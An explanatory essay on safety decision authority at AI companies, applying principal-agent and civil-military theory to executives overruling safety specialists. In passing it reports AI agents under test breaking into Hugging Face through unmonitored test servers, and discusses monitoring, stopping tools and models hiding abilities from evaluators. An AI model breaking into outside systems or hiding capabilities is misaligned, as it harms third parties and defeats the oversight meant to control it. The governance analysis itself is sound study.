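# Who has the final say on safety in AI companies, and what happens when executives overrule specialists

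## Safety decisions in AI companies and what counts as an override

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ specialists to judge whether those models are dangerous. These specialists test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, look for signs that it acts against its developers' intentions, and monitor how customers use it. At both companies the specialists advise, but the final decision is made by people at the top of the company, who are also responsible for revenue and release dates and may decide against the advice.

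This arrangement became a public dispute in 2026. California sued OpenAI in the autumn, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar accusation against their managers in November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which cited Axios. OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, describing its daily debates about safety as "often spirited and highly critical". These accounts could all be true, since a company can debate fiercely and still go against its specialists, and a specialist who loses a debate has not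 necessarily seen an executive overrule the team.

### Who takes part

Executives are the senior managers responsible for the whole business, including its income and deadlines. Specialist teams are staff employed for their knowledge of a particular risk. OpenAI (2025) described several of its specialist teams in an update for the Paris AI summit. Its preparedness team forecasts and measures capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, and its safety and alignment researchers work on making models reliable and obedient to human intent. Its platform safety teams write the usage rules, monitor how people use the models and act against those who break them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

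An advisory group sits between the specialists and the executives. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads a new model's test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. These details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

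Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and the chief executive then decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the two normally inform the board and a separate body of trustees after approving the report. The main difference from OpenAI is that a second person shares the decision. The experts who assess the risks do not make the final decision on a release at either company.

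### Releasing, halting and reporting

In principle, a company has more time to decide whether to release a model than to make any other safety decision, because it sets the date itself. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can later withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. A bad release mostly harms people outside the company, possibly very many of them. Delay, however, deprives users of whatever good the model would have done. Release can also be internal, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage from the launch to customers.

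A decision to halt training or testing comes up while the work is already running, and the people who notice something odd may have only hours to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation organisation METR, lists among those elements a promise to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Stopping is usually easy to undo, since engineers can resume from a saved copy, though the company loses computing time and falls behind schedule. Carrying on may cause harm that can't be undone, as it did for Hugging Face, which had no say in the test. Because the company bears the losses from a needless halt while others can bear the harm from a missed one, it has a reason to wait for more evidence than an outsider would want.

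A company can have the technical means to stop an AI system but nobody who feels entitled to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, listed on its *Safety* news page as Control Room. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

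A referral, meaning a report of a user to the police, concerns one person and whoever that person might hurt. If the threat is imminent, there are again only hours to decide, and the evidence is often a conversation that could reflect a plan, a piece of fiction or momentary distress. A company that stays silent may fail to prevent a killing, while one that reports too readily may send armed officers to a harmless person's home and expose private conversations, and neither mistake can be undone. OpenAI's framework mentions channels to law enforcement as one possible safeguard, but it covers only harm that reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One violent user would ordinarily fall far below that threshold, so it seems that the Safety Advisory Group's procedure was not built for most referrals and that the company needs another rule for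 who decides them.

### Four forms of override

An override is an executive decision that departs from what the responsible specialists recommended. The plain case is a chief executive who reads a recommendation and does the opposite. But an executive can get to the same result without ever contradicting anyone, and a definition that missed those routes would reward executives for using them. Four forms are worth separating, each with an invented example:

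- Reversing a recommendation. The biosecurity team asks for two more weeks of tests; the chief executive reads its report and releases the model on Monday.
- Leaving a warning unanswered. An engineer writes to a vice-president that nobody monitors the test servers at night; no reply comes, and the tests continue.
- Fixing a deadline that leaves no time for the judgement. A product head announces a launch for Friday and hands the evaluators the finished model on Wednesday, for tests that take ten days.
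- Never asking the specialists. A manager labels a powerful new feature a minor update, and the evaluation team learns of it from the press release.

The last two examples belong here even though the specialists made no recommendation, because an executive's choice is the reason they made none. The test is whether the question fell within the specialists' responsibility and whether they had a fair chance to answer it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction when they propose that companies record whether a challenge was accepted, overridden or ignored. They also point out that a release is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Executives can most easily avoid asking specialists about those earlier decisions, because no one has called a meeting to discuss them.

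Real cases mix these forms. In a New York Times report from September 2026, which ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and according to the employees no new security measures followed. On these details, the executives answered the warning by citing the deadline, although the headline describes it as ignored. The account is based on messages the newspaper saw and on interviews with anonymous employees, and it leaves open whether the two were responsible for that judgement or were worried colleagues.

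An executive who follows the responsible team's recommendation to release a model has not overridden anyone, even if one researcher objects. An executive who holds back a model that the specialists had cleared has overridden them, even though the decision is more cautious. Cases where the executive talks the specialists into changing their recommendation are harder to classify. If new evidence persuaded them, this is how advice should work. If they gave way because they feared for their jobs, the records will still show agreement, and anyone reading them later probably couldn't tell the difference.

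### Disagreement about facts and about values

Suppose an evaluator and a chief executive agree that a release has a one in a thousand chance of helping a criminal shut down a hospital network. The evaluator would wait a month for a better filter, but the chief executive would release now because the model would help many people during that month. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values, so more testing would not settle it. If the chief executive had thought the chance was one in a million, they would have disagreed about the facts, and more testing might have helped.

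Risk management mostly separates the question of how serious a risk is from the question of whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, treats risk analysis and risk evaluation as separate stages. Anthropic's risk reports are to include an assessment of the danger and a separate statement of whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also has one step for analysing a risk and another for deciding whether to accept it. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths. OpenAI uses the two thresholds for different purposes, and no experiment on a model could show which one is right.

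Expertise is a good guide to how dangerous a model is because specialists' errors can be exposed by tests, by other people repeating those tests, and sometimes by later events. Someone who has spent years on how models assist with laboratory work will usually estimate the danger of that assistance better than a manager will. Judgments about how much danger strangers should bear for the sake of a useful product can't be checked in the same way, so this expertise doesn't make the specialist an authority on them. The executive also has to weigh matters outside the specialists' work, such as how a delay would affect customers or whether the company can afford it.

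How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, and executives have no more special training in it than safety specialists do. Executives also have a financial interest in one of the answers, while the people who would suffer the harm usually have no part in the decision. The case for leaving the decision to executives is that the board or the law can hold them to account, so it is weak where that accountability is weak.

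*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so two competent evaluators may interpret the same results differently. What looks like a finding also often includes a value judgment. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, which is a decision about which mistake would be worse. A specialist who tells the chief executive that a model "has crossed the threshold" may be reporting only a measurement, or a measurement with considerable caution added. An executive who wants to weigh that caution differently has to ask which it is.

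An override is therefore not wrong in itself. The rules of both companies allow an executive to understand and accept the specialists' estimate and still decide that the benefits justify the risk. An executive with relevant information that the specialists lacked may also have good grounds to disagree with them about the facts. An executive who simply prefers a lower number has a weak case. Whether harm followed is a poor test of these decisions, because a careless decision can turn out well. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision by the evidence, the stated uncertainty and the written answer to the warning. They mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients, an example of how outcomes can mislead.

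This defence fits some of the four forms much better than others. It fits the reversed recommendation, where the executive has at least seen what the specialists think. It hardly fits the impossible deadline or the question no one asked, because an executive cannot knowingly accept a risk that nobody had a chance to estimate. Whether it fits the unanswered warning depends on whether the executive read and weighed the message, which no one can tell from the lack of a reply.

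### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules, while real authority is actual influence over the outcome. If a chief executive has no time to study a long evaluation and signs whatever the advisory group recommends, the executive has the formal authority but the group has most of the real authority. In one economic model of this split, real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

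A team with a written right to stop a launch may still depend on executives for its budget, its testing time and its members' careers. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, and members serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, which is sensible because the group could otherwise block a release just by failing to answer. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the rules alone how much weight a recommendation carries, though the rules do not prove that members defer to the people who appoint them.

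Events can also deprive executives of real authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that when a system changes faster than people can understand it, formal authority may remain while practical control disappears. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Throughout that time, OpenAI's executives had the right to stop the tests but little idea that the traffic was a reason to do so. The two employees had warned about monitoring. If their account is accurate, the executives who set that warning aside to keep to the schedule also gave up one way they might have discovered the problem.

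## Principal-agent theory and the choice of who has the final say

Economists treat an executive as a principal, who delegates a task, and a specialist as an agent, who does the task and learns more about it in the process. The two want somewhat different things, so the principal has to choose whether to keep the final decision or give it to the agent. Economists studied this choice with ordinary companies and banks in mind, and their results apply only partly to AI companies.

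Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They argued that whether a principal gains by giving up the right to decide depends mostly on how hard each side then looks for information.

### The Aghion-Tirole model

An executive and a specialist face several possible projects and can carry out one of them or none. In an AI company, the projects might be different ways of releasing a model, such as to everyone at once, to a few vetted customers, or with a filter on questions about biology. At first neither can tell the projects apart. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some projects are bad enough that picking one at random would be worse.

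Both then investigate. With probability E the executive learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the specialist does. The executive gets a benefit B from their own favourite project but only aB from the specialist's favourite. The specialist gets b from their own favourite and only cb from the executive's. Aghion and Tirole call the shares a and c congruence. If a were 1, the executive would lose nothing by following the specialist.

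Suppose the executive keeps the final say. An executive who has learned the answer picks their own favourite, whatever the specialist recommends. An executive who has learned nothing approves the specialist's recommendation, if there is one, because aB is better than zero. The executive can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eaB.

If the specialist has the final say, an informed specialist picks their own favourite, and an uninformed one accepts the executive's suggestion, if there is one. The executive can then expect

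eaB + (1 − e)EB.

How hard the specialist looks depends on which rule applies. Suppose that looking costs the specialist e²/2, so that each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. When the executive keeps the say, the specialist's own payoff is Ecb + (1 − E)eb − e²/2. Raising e slightly brings in (1 − E)b and costs e, so the specialist stops where the two are equal:

e = (1 − E)b.

When the specialist has the say, the payoff is eb + (1 − e)Ecb − e²/2, and the same reasoning gives

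e = b(1 − Ec).

The second figure is higher whenever c is below 1. Specialists without the final say get their way only when the executive has learned nothing, so the more often the executive steps in, the less they gain from a finding. Frequent overriding therefore makes them look less hard, even if they are neither lazy nor resentful. An executive who overrode specialists without having learned anything would presumably discourage them just as much, without bringing better information to the decision.

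Peter Feaver's agency model of the military starts from a different and more familiar worry, that an agent will misbehave when nobody is watching. Closer checking improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. But Aghion and Tirole's specialist has to find something nobody knows yet, and close intervention gives the specialist less reason to search.

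### A worked example

With B = 1, b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and the executive's effort E fixed at 0.5, the specialist's effort is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the executive has the final say and 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6 if the specialist has it. In the full model, the executive also chooses E.

| | Executive keeps the say | Specialist has the say |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's effort, e | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Executive's payoff if a = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
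| Executive's payoff if a = 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When a = 0.9, the executive does better by delegating the decision. The specialist's choices are nearly as good for the executive as the executive's own, and the extra effort more than makes up the difference. When a = 0.6, the executive does better by keeping the decision, because delegating would too often lead to a choice worth little to them. The two rules are equally good for the executive at a = 0.75.

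That break-even point rises with the executive's own knowledge. If E is 0.2, delegating is the better choice once a exceeds about 0.69, and if E is 0.8, a has to exceed about 0.86. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep decisions they know well from experience and delegate unfamiliar ones. By that reasoning, a chief executive who has launched many products but never studied how a model could help someone build a weapon has more reason to delegate judgements about weapons risk than judgements about product launches.

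The specialist's trust in the executive also matters. If c were 1, the specialist would be equally happy with the executive's choice and would work just as hard without the final say, so the executive would have no reason to give it up. If c were 0, delegating would benefit the executive once a reached about 0.67. Trust also affects what the specialist shares. If the executive keeps the final say, an evaluator with an early suspicion that would make the executive's own investigation easier gains from sharing it only if c is greater than e. In the example, c is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so the evaluator shares it. If c were 0.3, the evaluator would do better to keep quiet. An evaluator with the final say always gains from a better-informed executive, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would hold in every extension of the model.

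Urgent decisions, like an overfull schedule, shift real authority to subordinates, because an executive who checks a proposal only briefly is more likely to approve it. Aghion and Tirole consider a single subordinate, but in an AI company the proposal may come from the product team, and haste would then give real authority to that team rather than to the evaluators.

This also makes real authority hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but they warn that people who expect a refusal stop making proposals. If a company has no overrides on record, its executives may defer to their specialists, or its specialists may have stopped making proposals. Aghion and Tirole support their predictions mainly with examples from companies such as General Electric, and say only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

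### Promises not to overrule

An executive could do better still by promising the specialist the final say and then breaking the promise. In the example with a = 0.9, a specialist who believes the promise puts in an effort of 0.6. If the executive then makes the decision anyway whenever the executive is informed, the payoff is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.77, more than under either honest arrangement. But specialists can foresee this, and if they don't believe the promise, their effort drops back to 0.4.

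Aghion and Tirole avoid the problem by assuming that an employee can hold an irrevocable right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) reject that assumption in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They hold that nobody can contract over decision rights inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can only delegate informally, through a promise that lasts as long as keeping it is in the boss's interest.

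The worked example shows roughly when that is. Suppose the specialist's choice always yields nine tenths of the executive's best result. Overruling an informed specialist gains the executive 0.1 once. If specialists then never believe the promise again, the executive loses 0.06 (0.74 minus 0.68) on every later decision. Two later decisions outweigh the gain, so an executive who expects many should keep the promise. But if one release is worth ten times an ordinary decision, overruling gains 1, and it takes 17 ordinary decisions for the losses to exceed the gain. The promise is therefore weakest for the largest releases, where specialists would most want to rely on it.

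Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that a patient superior may develop a reputation for overruling people only in important matters, because leaving the small ones alone encourages initiative. That reputation would do little to protect a safety team's most serious warnings from being overruled, since they tend to concern important matters.

A specialist's refusal is also easier to reverse than an approval, because an executive can overturn a refusal the next week but can't undo the publication of a model's weights. OpenAI's rules already let its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, and the company can rewrite those rules. If Baker and colleagues are right, stronger wording in such rules would help only if someone other than the executives could enforce it.

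### Telling executives what they already believe

So far the specialist has either reported honestly or kept quiet. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed why a specialist might slant the report, even when the boss wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough impression of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate, and the boss wants to reward that work. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the estimate against little except their own impression, so the employee does well to find out what the boss thinks and report something close to it.

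Suppose a chief executive believes a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a serious attack, and an evaluator's tests point to 5 percent. If the executive rates evaluators on whether their judgement seems sound, the evaluator will look more competent reporting 2 percent than 5. The executive has no independent way to recognise good work, so an honest attempt to reward it puts pressure on evaluators to move their estimates towards the executive's, even though the executive never asked for agreement.

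Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to drop performance-related pay for such employees, so that they have no reason to conform. The firm then gives up some of their effort in exchange for honesty. He also expected decisions to become more centralised, which seems reasonable because a boss has little reason to delegate when advice merely repeats the boss's own view.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off by showing that an optimally designed contract can get the employee both to work and to report truthfully. Incentive pay therefore does not inevitably produce yes-men. This result is less reassuring for a company that relies on a manager's general impression at the yearly review.

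Hanson raised a different objection. If Prendergast's account were complete, bosses would hide their opinions until the reports were in, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. One of his explanations is that managers' own bosses may judge them by whether their staff agree with them, which gives managers a reason to let staff know what to say. Hanson has no data for this conjecture, but if it is right, unanimous advice reaching a board could be a sign of pressure on staff lower in the company.

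The problem should be smaller where somebody can check the answer. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model finds software flaws, but nobody can easily check an estimate that a release has a 5 percent chance of leading to a disaster, because a year without a disaster would be likely whether the chance was 5 percent or 1 percent. Specialists are probably most exposed to this pressure when they give the overall judgements that executives most need.

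Fear of rejection can distort advice, as can worries about pay and career. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who ranks the projects as the boss does but doesn't share the boss's interest in rejecting all of them. To avoid a rejection, the adviser leans towards the option that looks better to the boss, even when both would be happier with another one. A safety team might likewise recommend a cheap filter over a slower, more expensive safeguard that would be better for everyone, because it expects executives to accept the filter and fears that if it asks for the better safeguard, they will approve neither.

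### Why disagreement can improve decisions

In the Aghion-Tirole model, differences of interest are mostly harmful. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) shows how they can also help. In its model, a boss chooses a project and an employee carries it out, and each has a favourite. The employee works hardest on a project they like or expect to succeed. If both have the same favourite, the boss can choose it and ignore unwelcome evidence. If their favourites differ, the boss needs evidence to win the employee's effort, and so has a reason to choose the project the evidence supports. Staff also find the choice more believable. The drawback is that employees work less enthusiastically on projects they dislike.

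AI safety specialists mostly check decisions that others carry out, so a closer comparison is the bank risk manager in Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's *Financial Risk Management*. A trader chooses between a riskier and a safer asset, and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so he prefers the riskier asset. Both can see a signal that suggests which asset will pay off. The risk manager is less likely to approve an asset that goes against the signal, which gives a trader who wants approval a reason to follow the signal.

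A simple example shows how much a risk manager can help. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, and the risk manager's cost of approving a purchase is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. A trader who needs no approval follows a signal for the safer asset only if success with the riskier asset would pay her less than about 2.3 times as much as success with the safer one. If she needs approval from a risk manager who earns the same whichever asset succeeds, that limit rises to about 5.4 times, because the evidence now affects both her chance of a payoff and her chance of approval. If the risk manager earns twice as much from the riskier asset, the limit is only about 2.7 times, which removes most of the benefit of having a risk manager.

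The check can also fail if the trader's rewards are very steep, if the assets are riskier, or if traders get lenient treatment in return for favours such as a job on the trading side. Landier and colleagues mention the French bank Société Générale, whose own inquiry into a $7.7 billion loss from fraudulent trading in 2008 referred to collusion between the trader and a middle-office employee. A safety researcher who hopes to move to a better-paid product team could face a milder version of the same temptation.

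OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit this description, because their specialists advise on releases but do not approve them. A product head who wants to launch needs approval from the chief executive, who also gains from a successful launch. The chief executive is therefore more like the risk manager with a share in the riskier asset.

The two theories also seem to have opposite implications for pay. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving specialists a share of the profits brings their recommendations closer to what the executive wants, so the executive can safely leave more decisions to them. In the banking model, a reviewer who shares in the upside can no longer serve as a check. Which model applies depends on whether the profits reflect everything at stake. Paying specialists in shares could help if the company bears the full cost of its mistakes, but if most of the harm would fall on other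 people, it gives reviewers the same reason to take risks as everyone else in the company.

The evidence that independent colleagues improve decisions comes from ordinary business performance. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counts top executives as independent if they joined the firm before its current chief executive took office. Firms with fewer independent executives tended to be less profitable and more loosely managed. This is a correlation, and profit is a poor measure of safety. The finding is still relevant to who should choose the members of an advisory group. At OpenAI, the leadership chooses the members of the group that advises it.

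### Boards, executives and people outside the company

Aghion and Tirole begin their paper with a chain of authority in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A chief executive is therefore the specialists' principal and the board's agent. In the formulas, B is the executive's benefit, which may include a bonus or a reputation for shipping products. The board may value the same choices differently.

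We can redo the worked example from the board's side, with x as the value the board places on the executive's choice and s as the value it places on the specialist's. The board's expected value is 0.5x + 0.2s if the executive has the final say and 0.2x + 0.6s if the specialist does, so the board does better with the specialist in charge whenever s is more than three quarters of x. Suppose a is 0.6, so that the executive wants to keep the decision, but the board values both choices equally. The board should then want the specialist to decide, because that raises the chance that somebody finds a worthwhile option from 70 to 80 percent. Executives are therefore poor judges of whether they should have the final say, even when they calculate correctly. Whether a board can act on its own answer depends on its powers and on what the executives tell it.

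The model assumes that nothing happens if nobody learns anything, so a busy executive who knows nothing relies on the specialist. This assumption fits AI companies badly, because once a company has announced a launch date, the launch goes ahead by default. The executive can then follow the schedule, and the specialist gains no real authority from the executive's ignorance. The OpenAI executives who answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release date appear to have been in this position, if the employees' account is right. For the model's logic to hold, the company would have to stop a release unless the specialists had finished their work.

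These models leave out the people whom a release might harm. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* concludes that control should go to whoever has most at stake, but it counts only effects on members of the organisation. If everyone were counted, the party with most at stake in a dangerous release would often be the public, which has no part in the decision. Giving the decision to specialists would help the public only to the extent that their choices serve it better than the executives' choices do. That may often be the case for severe risks, but specialists have their own interests, and one who expects blame for an accident and no credit for a useful product could be too cautious.

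Liability law can make executives consider some of the harm they would otherwise ignore. Aghion and Tirole describe the legal view that a principal with the power to intervene should answer for damage the agent cannot afford to pay for. They warn that such rules can lead firms to split off their risky activities instead of making them safer. Liability also works only up to the amount a company can pay, and the worst harms from a model could far exceed that amount.

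## Civil-military theory and the overruling of expert advice

In a democracy, elected politicians command generals who usually know far more about war than they do. Scholars of civil-military relations have argued for decades about how far politicians should defer to that knowledge. The economists' models compare arrangements by how good the results are for the principal. Civil-military scholars also ask who has the right to decide, even if the decision turns out badly. The same question arises when an AI executive overrules a safety team.

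### Why politicians command generals

The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn wrote in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021) that civilians command the military because voters choose them and can remove them, and because the Constitution makes them responsible for national security, not because they are wiser. The National Defense University includes the article in its readings for senior officers. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes the public as delegating authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. On this view, civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they know less about war.

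An older reason for military obedience is the fear that an army able to defend a country could take it over. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, describes the field's central concern as how to have a military strong enough to protect society and obedient enough not to threaten it. A team of AI evaluators could hardly seize its company by force, so this reason for strict obedience does not apply. The argument from elections might still apply in some form.

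### A protected sphere for professionals

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that politicians decide whom to fight, when, and with what budget, while officers decide how to fight. He called this division of labour objective control. Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* describes it as a bargain in which politicians leave officers alone within their own field, and officers stay out of politics and serve any legitimate government. Huntington expected the bargain to keep the military politically weak without making it worse at fighting.

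In an AI company, a similar bargain would let executives decide how much risk to accept, while specialists would decide how to test a model and what the results meant. This is close to the division between values and facts. Its advantage is that executives would have no right to demand a lower estimate of the danger.

It is difficult to draw the line between military and political decisions. Feaver and Kohn observe that civilian leaders draw it wherever they choose and may move it as the political stakes or the technology change. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) rejects the separation, arguing that all war is political, and suggests that Huntington's influence helps explain American failures in long campaigns against insurgents. The length of a safety test raises the same difficulty. An evaluator may need ten days to get a reliable result, but the company loses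 ten days of sales. Whichever group sets the length alone, specialists or executives, controls both the release date and how much anyone learns about the danger.

*Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, raises the further objection that Huntington seems to argue in a circle, since he defines civilian control through military professionalism and professionalism through willingness to obey civilians. The bargain may answer this objection, because it gives officers a reason to obey. Huntington also predicted that the United States could stay secure in the Cold War only by becoming a more conservative society, but Feaver replies that it became more individualistic and won anyway. This failed prediction counts against Huntington's view of society more than against the idea of a protected sphere.

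### Close questioning by leaders

Eliot Cohen argues in *Supreme Command* (2002) that good leaders involve themselves in the professionals' work. He studied Winston Churchill and other wartime statesmen who, according to the Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe*, learned enough about the details of war to ask officers hard questions. They kept asking throughout the war, and they promoted people who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak bluntly but know that the civilian will decide.

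Cohen rejects two alternatives, according to a Hoover Institution account. In one, civilians set the strategy and generals simply carry it out, as in the Vietnam War. In the other, civilians largely leave strategy to the generals. The Harvard Crimson (2002) reported a talk in which Cohen faulted President Lyndon Johnson for not asking his generals tough questions about Vietnam. He also said that leaders should try to understand officers' views without deferring to them, and that dialogue was different from bullying. The leaders in his historical examples did not always keep to that distinction, since they might "coax or bully", according to the Ashbrook review.

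If evaluators estimated that a release had a 5 percent chance of enabling a serious attack, a chief executive who followed Cohen's advice would question them before accepting or rejecting the estimate. The executive might ask what test result would have changed their minds, or whether the model could have hidden an ability from them. Such questions can expose a weak estimate or persuade a sceptical executive that the estimate is sound. But they may also reveal which answer the executive wants, and Prendergast's work on yes-men suggests that staff will then supply it. Evaluators who face an hour of questions about every high estimate and none about the low ones will soon notice which the executive prefers. An executive who wants honest advice therefore has to question reassuring reports just as closely.

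Cohen's evidence comes largely from leaders who won, so it is hard to tell how often the same behaviour fails. A teaching note printed alongside Feaver and Kohn's article reports that American presidents and defence secretaries sometimes directed military operations closely during the Cold War and sometimes did not, with inconsistent results. Close involvement may work well mainly for leaders with unusual judgement.

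### Monitoring and punishment

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians as principals and officers as their agents. An officer "works" by doing what the civilians want and "shirks" by pursuing something else, however energetically. A general who wins a battle by ignoring instructions has shirked, because civilians want not only to win wars but also to make the important decisions themselves and to choose which decisions to leave to officers.

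According to *Agency Theory*, Feaver assumes that officers value their honour and independence, and favour policies that give them overwhelming force and do not risk their lives needlessly. They may therefore exaggerate a threat, or the cost of a mission they dislike. The article compares them to a car mechanic, who knows more than the customer about what is wrong with the car and earns more from an expensive repair.

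Civilians can watch for shirking by choosing officers carefully, relying on journalists or rival services to raise the alarm, carrying out audits, or taking back powers they had delegated. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* adds that the more resources monitoring takes, the less closely civilians are likely to monitor, and the more shirking will go unnoticed. In earlier models, officers caught shirking were punished automatically. Feaver argued that officers also consider whether civilians will really punish them, since a government may not dare to discipline a popular general.

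In a simplified version of this reasoning, an agent shirks when

gain > chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty.

Suppose an officer would gain 10 by quietly delaying an operation he dislikes. The chance that civilians notice is 0.5, the chance that they then punish him is 0.3, and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6, which is less than his gain, so he shirks. If closer monitoring raises the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 10.8 and he complies.

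Monitoring alone can't solve the problem. If the chance of punishment were only 0.2, the expected penalty would be 8 even with certain detection, and the officer would still shirk. Civilians could instead try to reduce the gain from shirking, for example by appointing someone who shares more of their aims. An officer who would gain only 5 from the delay would comply even under the original monitoring.

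A safety team could shirk by stretching a three-day test to two weeks to miss a launch date, exaggerating a danger to get more staff, or leaving a workable safeguard out of its report so that delay looks like the only responsible choice. Shirking can also make a release easier, as when an evaluator skips the dull tests and signs the form, or softens a finding to please the product team when the executive wanted an honest estimate. An evaluator who openly tells the chief executive that a release would be reckless is doing the job.

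Executives often can't tell an exaggerated warning from an honest one, so the threat of punishment can deter both. Suppose an evaluator values giving an honest warning at 4, but there is a 0.2 chance that executives will mistake it for exaggeration and impose a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 8, which is more than 4, so the evaluator keeps quiet. Monitoring and punishment therefore work better for ensuring that a team runs its tests than for getting honest estimates of danger.

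### The right to be wrong

Feaver's best-known claim is that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong". They may make a decision that experts consider a mistake, and the experts must carry it out even if it is one. In a column about one of President Barack Obama's wartime decisions, Feaver (2011) wrote that the president might well be wrong about the strategy, and argued that if he was, it was up to the voters to respond.

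This right has limits. According to Feaver and Kohn, officers must refuse illegal orders, but they may not refuse a legal order because they think it immoral or unwise. Before a decision, they must privately tell their leaders what those leaders do not want to hear. Leaders may ask for a plan that the military considers bad, if only to see why it is bad.

Officers also answer to Congress. Before Congress confirms senior officers, its committees require them to promise under oath to give their personal professional opinion when asked. Congress can't make them reveal what they told the president in confidence. Still, a president who exercises the right to be wrong by overruling the generals can't be sure their disagreement will stay secret.

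Under Feaver's position, soldiers may die carrying out a bad order that their commanders could have quietly blocked. *Agency Theory* quotes the conclusion that a republic would do better with "foolish working" than with "enlightened shirking". One reason is that voters couldn't judge politicians whose mistakes were secretly corrected by officers. Officers might also be wrong about which decisions needed correcting.

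People who accept that civilians have the last word can still disagree about how often they should use it. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) distinguishes two camps in the debate about wartime decisions. Professional supremacists worry most that civilians will micromanage a war and give the military too little say, while civilian supremacists worry most that civilians will fail to direct the important decisions when the military disagrees. Feaver tested both views on a decision in which the president went against his main commanders.

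### The 2007 surge in Iraq

In late 2006, with the war in Iraq going badly, President George W. Bush decided to send more troops. His key commanders recommended against this "surge". Owens recounts in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq* that Bush replaced the military and civilian leaders who favoured the existing approach and chose General David Petraeus to carry out the new one.

Feaver concluded that the episode vindicated neither camp. There would have been no surge if Bush had deferred to his commanders, but if he had simply imposed his decision, the generals might have revolted and political support at home might have collapsed. Feaver thought Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better than either would have alone.

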